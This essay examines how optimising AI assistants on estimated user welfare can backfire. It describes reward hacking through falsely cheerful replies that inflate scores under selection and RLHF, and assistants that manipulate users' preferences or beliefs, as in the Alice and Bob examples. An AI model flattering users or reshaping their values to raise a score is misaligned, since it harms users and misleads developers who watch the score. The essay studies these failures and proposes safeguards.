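Suppose an assistant drafts 100 replies and sends the one with the highest estimated welfare. The estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with true welfare. Both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average reply. The highest of the 100 estimates is about 2.5 on average, but the expected true welfare of that reply is only 0.4 × 2.5, or 1.0. The other 1.5 is overestimation, because a reply is more likely to get the highest estimate if its welfare has been overestimated.

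The user still does better than with a reply picked at random, and drafting more replies would help a little more. Random errors remove much of the possible benefit but do no harm. A calibrated model would also have predicted the gain of 1.0 correctly.

The result changes if the assistant can find replies that the model badly overrates. Suppose one draft in a thousand is falsely cheerful and tells the woman that everyone comes to enjoy a long drive. The model scores such replies at 6, but their true welfare is −2. The assistant sends one whenever it appears among the drafts.

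| Replies drafted | Chance of a falsely cheerful one | Average welfare, random errors only | Average welfare with cheerful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.30 | −0.79 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.54 | −2.00 |

Testing the model on ordinary replies would hardly reveal the problem, because the cheerful ones only reduce the correlation from 0.40 to 0.38. The score describes typical replies about equally well in both cases, but using it as a target helps in one case and does harm in the other.

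Training on a welfare estimate can do more damage than using it to choose among drafts, because training makes high-scoring replies more common. In RLHF with the usual measure of drift, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the weight of the penalty for drift, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Falsely cheerful replies grow from 0.1 percent of the total to 1.7 percent if β is 2, 20 percent if β is 1, and 96 percent if β is 0.5. The average score rises too, so a developer watching it would think training was going well.

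These numbers are invented, but something similar happened with the shopping assistants trained on immediate ratings, whose customers became more satisfied as their purchases got worse. Denton and colleagues give recommender systems, which choose what people see online, as an earlier case. Companies first trained them to get clicks, then recognised that what people click on often doesn't serve their longer-term interests, and switched to what they called long-term value. In practice they mostly measured this by whether people kept coming back. Addicted users also keep coming back, so measuring over a longer period did little to fix the problem.

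### Known errors as targets

Errors in the World Values Survey estimates would matter in the same way if an institution acted on them. Models underrated income, particularly in poorer countries, and most overrated education. Suppose an aid agency can fund either cash grants or adult classes in a poor country. The grants would raise life satisfaction by 0.3 points and the classes by 0.1, but a model estimates 0.2 and 0.25. The agency would choose the classes and achieve a third of the possible gain. If it ranked hundreds of projects this way, the top of the list would fill up with projects that the model overrates.

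The actual risk is uncertain, because the survey does not show what a grant would do for anyone and the models that underrated income are now old. But an agency would have to rule out such errors before using a ranking to allocate its money.

Estimates are also least accurate for the people with most at stake. Suppose a calibrated model's estimates of life satisfaction correlate 0.55 with people's reports, and a support service contacts everyone whose estimate is below 5. If reports are normally distributed with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.2, the service would miss about two-thirds of the people who rate their lives at 2. Asking people the survey question directly would find most of them.

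### Changing the person instead of the life

An assistant can also raise someone's satisfaction by changing their expectations or tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging good habits. So it soothes Alice's worries and helps her order fast food. She ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

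Carroll and colleagues write R_θ for the way a person in state of mind θ judges what happens. The state of mind includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's actions can change it. A developer therefore has to decide which version of the person does the judging, and each of the obvious choices can go wrong:

- *Each moment judged by the person at that moment.* Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a believer and rates further ones at +100. A system that adds up his ratings will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead.
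- *Everything judged by the person at the start.* Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that goes by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he now rates every step at −10.
- *Everything judged by the person at the end.* The assistant can ignore all objections along the way, provided that the person eventually approves. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

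Both wellbeing proposals call for a longer horizon. This would expose influence that people come to resent, such as clickbait, which gets attention at first but loses trust later. It would also give a system time to influence people more slowly, and longer to benefit from doing so. Follow-up questions after several weeks would penalise a false reassurance that the user has seen through, but reward one that the user still believes.

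Suppose the woman takes the distant job, and after a year of talking to her assistant she rates her life at 7.4 instead of the 6.9 she would otherwise have given. The assistant may have improved her life by helping her negotiate flexible hours. It may have persuaded her that most people are miserable, so she rates the same life higher. Or it may have taught her to care less about her friends. A reward based on her rating would be the same in all three cases.

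Researchers could detect a change in how she uses the scale by asking her to rate the same few descriptions of other people's lives before and after. No measurement can settle the case of the friends, because hedonists and objective list theorists could disagree about it, and a desire theorist would have to decide whether her old desires or her new ones matter.

Banning all influence would be a poor solution, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to be changed. Carroll and colleagues instead propose that an assistant's behaviour π should be at least as good as doing nothing from every point of view the person could come to hold:

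EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total of R_θ. Telling the woman how long the drive takes at rush hour would probably pass, because she would want to know this whether she ends up loving her career or her evenings. Persuading her that friends don't matter would fail, because she would object to it now. The rule can be too strict, though. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including this one, and found that each either encouraged bad influence or ruled out too much. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

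### Whether welfare is the right goal

Some objections would apply even to perfect estimates. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to proposals by the psychologist Kahneman and some economists to judge policies by happiness, because he thinks happiness and welfare are different. *Position* partly agrees, noting that a woman in labour or an athlete in training can be in great discomfort while doing something they value. It defines wellbeing broadly, as how well a person's life functions over the longer term. This definition avoids equating welfare with pleasure, but doesn't specify how much an increase in regret should count against progress towards a goal. A developer would have to decide that, because a reward has to be a number.

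Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a single number can always represent what people value. The woman may have no fixed rate at which she would trade her career against her friendships, in which case any rate a model gives is made up. Training on preferences has the same problem. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

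Paternalism is the most familiar objection. *Position* answers that people would choose the mode themselves, could leave it or overrule it at any time, and would get a short explanation whenever the assistant disagreed with them. They could also choose whether it acts as a concierge that does as asked, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. This is a strong reply, because someone who asks for a coach has consented to being challenged. The paper concedes that default settings and labels can still steer people. Consent also doesn't help people who never switch the mode on, and they may include many of those whom flattery harms most.

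When advice or policy affects several people, a welfare-based objective also has to combine their interests. Suppose one programme would raise ten contented people from 8 to 8.4, and another would raise one miserable person from 2 to 5. The first has the larger total gain, 4 points against 3. Anyone who thinks the miserable person should come first can give more weight to gains for people with low ratings, for instance by adding up the square roots of the ratings. The gains are then 0.70 and 0.82, so the second programme has the larger gain. But this depends on knowing who is miserable. If a model estimated that person's rating at 5.5 instead of 2, they would get little extra weight. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and according to which values. Stating this would at least open such choices to criticism.

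Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace both preferences and welfare with standards that suit an AI system's role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A general assistant would try to meet the standards for a good assistant, much as a lawyer tries to meet those of the legal profession. It wouldn't need to score a whole life, but it would probably still need welfare estimates, because a good assistant would warn someone about a harmful choice and would have to recognise the harm first.

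*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes *thick models of value*, which would represent why someone wants something as well as what they want. Someone who puts career before relationships may be following their own ambition or giving in to social pressure, and their choices look the same either way. A thick model should distinguish the two, and separate lasting values from addictions and fads, without imposing one picture of a good life. Knowing whether ambition or pressure was behind her choice would help an adviser of the woman with the job offer more than a more precise prediction of her satisfaction. However, the paper describes the approach as mostly theoretical so far, with few working examples.

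### What the laboratories ask of their models

The leading developers' published principles give welfare a smaller role. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to intent the foundation. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing reliable work, and supporting agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves.

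*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec about something close to affective forecasting. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, GPT (the Spec's name for the model) may point this out and help them reflect, but it must not treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. According to the Spec, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse. Under these rules, GPT could tell the woman that the drive may wear her down, but if she still wanted to accept, it should write the letter.

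In March 2026, OpenAI described benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. One reason it gave was that if models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

An optional wellbeing mode seems compatible with this. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A user who asks to be challenged is therefore giving an instruction like any other. The Spec also tells models not to say what they think people want to hear, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

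Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and judgement than OpenAI's Spec does, and Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec has widened this difference. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic treats attention to a user's wellbeing as part of being helpful. It asks Claude to consider the person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Anthropic gives welfare a more explicit place than OpenAI does, but leaves Claude to balance it against what the user wants. Neither company's document makes a numerical estimate of welfare the goal.

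### Uses that demand less of the estimate

A developer can get much of the benefit of a welfare score without maximising it. In the example with falsely cheerful replies, suppose the assistant picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of its drafts instead of always sending the highest-scoring one. Falsely cheerful replies are 0.1 percent of all drafts, so they make up at most 1 percent of that tenth. Average welfare is then about 0.68, close to the 0.72 from sending the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, and it does not fall as the number of drafts grows, as it does when the assistant always sends the highest-scoring one. The 1 percent limit no longer holds if training has already made falsely cheerful replies common, so the drafts have to come from a model that has not been trained on the score.

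Separate checks for honesty and for following the request, used alongside the score, give further protection if they don't share the score's errors. A check only for false statements would miss a reply that describes the salary truthfully but leaves out the drive.

Estimates could also serve as warnings. *Position* suggests watching for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. The assistant could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. A question is a sensible response because many warnings will be wrong. Suppose 5 percent of users are heading for trouble, and a detector flags 80 percent of them along with 10 percent of everyone else. Only about 30 percent of the people it flags are heading for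 trouble. Refusing to help the others would do them much more harm than asking a needless question.

Developers can use survey data to correct some errors in advance, for instance by subtracting the amount by which a model is known to overestimate wellbeing in a particular country. But a correction fitted to ordinary answers may fail after training, because training favors answers that the corrected estimates still rate too highly. Developers would need to collect new reports from users after each round of training and compare them with the model's estimates.

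An assistant that accounted for its margin of error would often make no recommendation. Suppose a calibrated model estimates that the woman would be 0.13 points more satisfied if she kept her present job, and its error for one person has a standard deviation of 1 point. There would then be only a 55 percent chance that staying is better for her. The assistant would help her more by saying that it can't tell and asking about things that could change the answer, such as whether her hours would be flexible and how often she sees her friends.

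Users should be able to overrule an assistant that advises them. If training counts each overruling as a failure, the assistant can improve its score by arguing more persuasively, whether or not it is right. It would be safer to leave those decisions out of the reward and ask the users later how things went. Developers could then check the welfare estimates against their answers and those of users who followed the advice.
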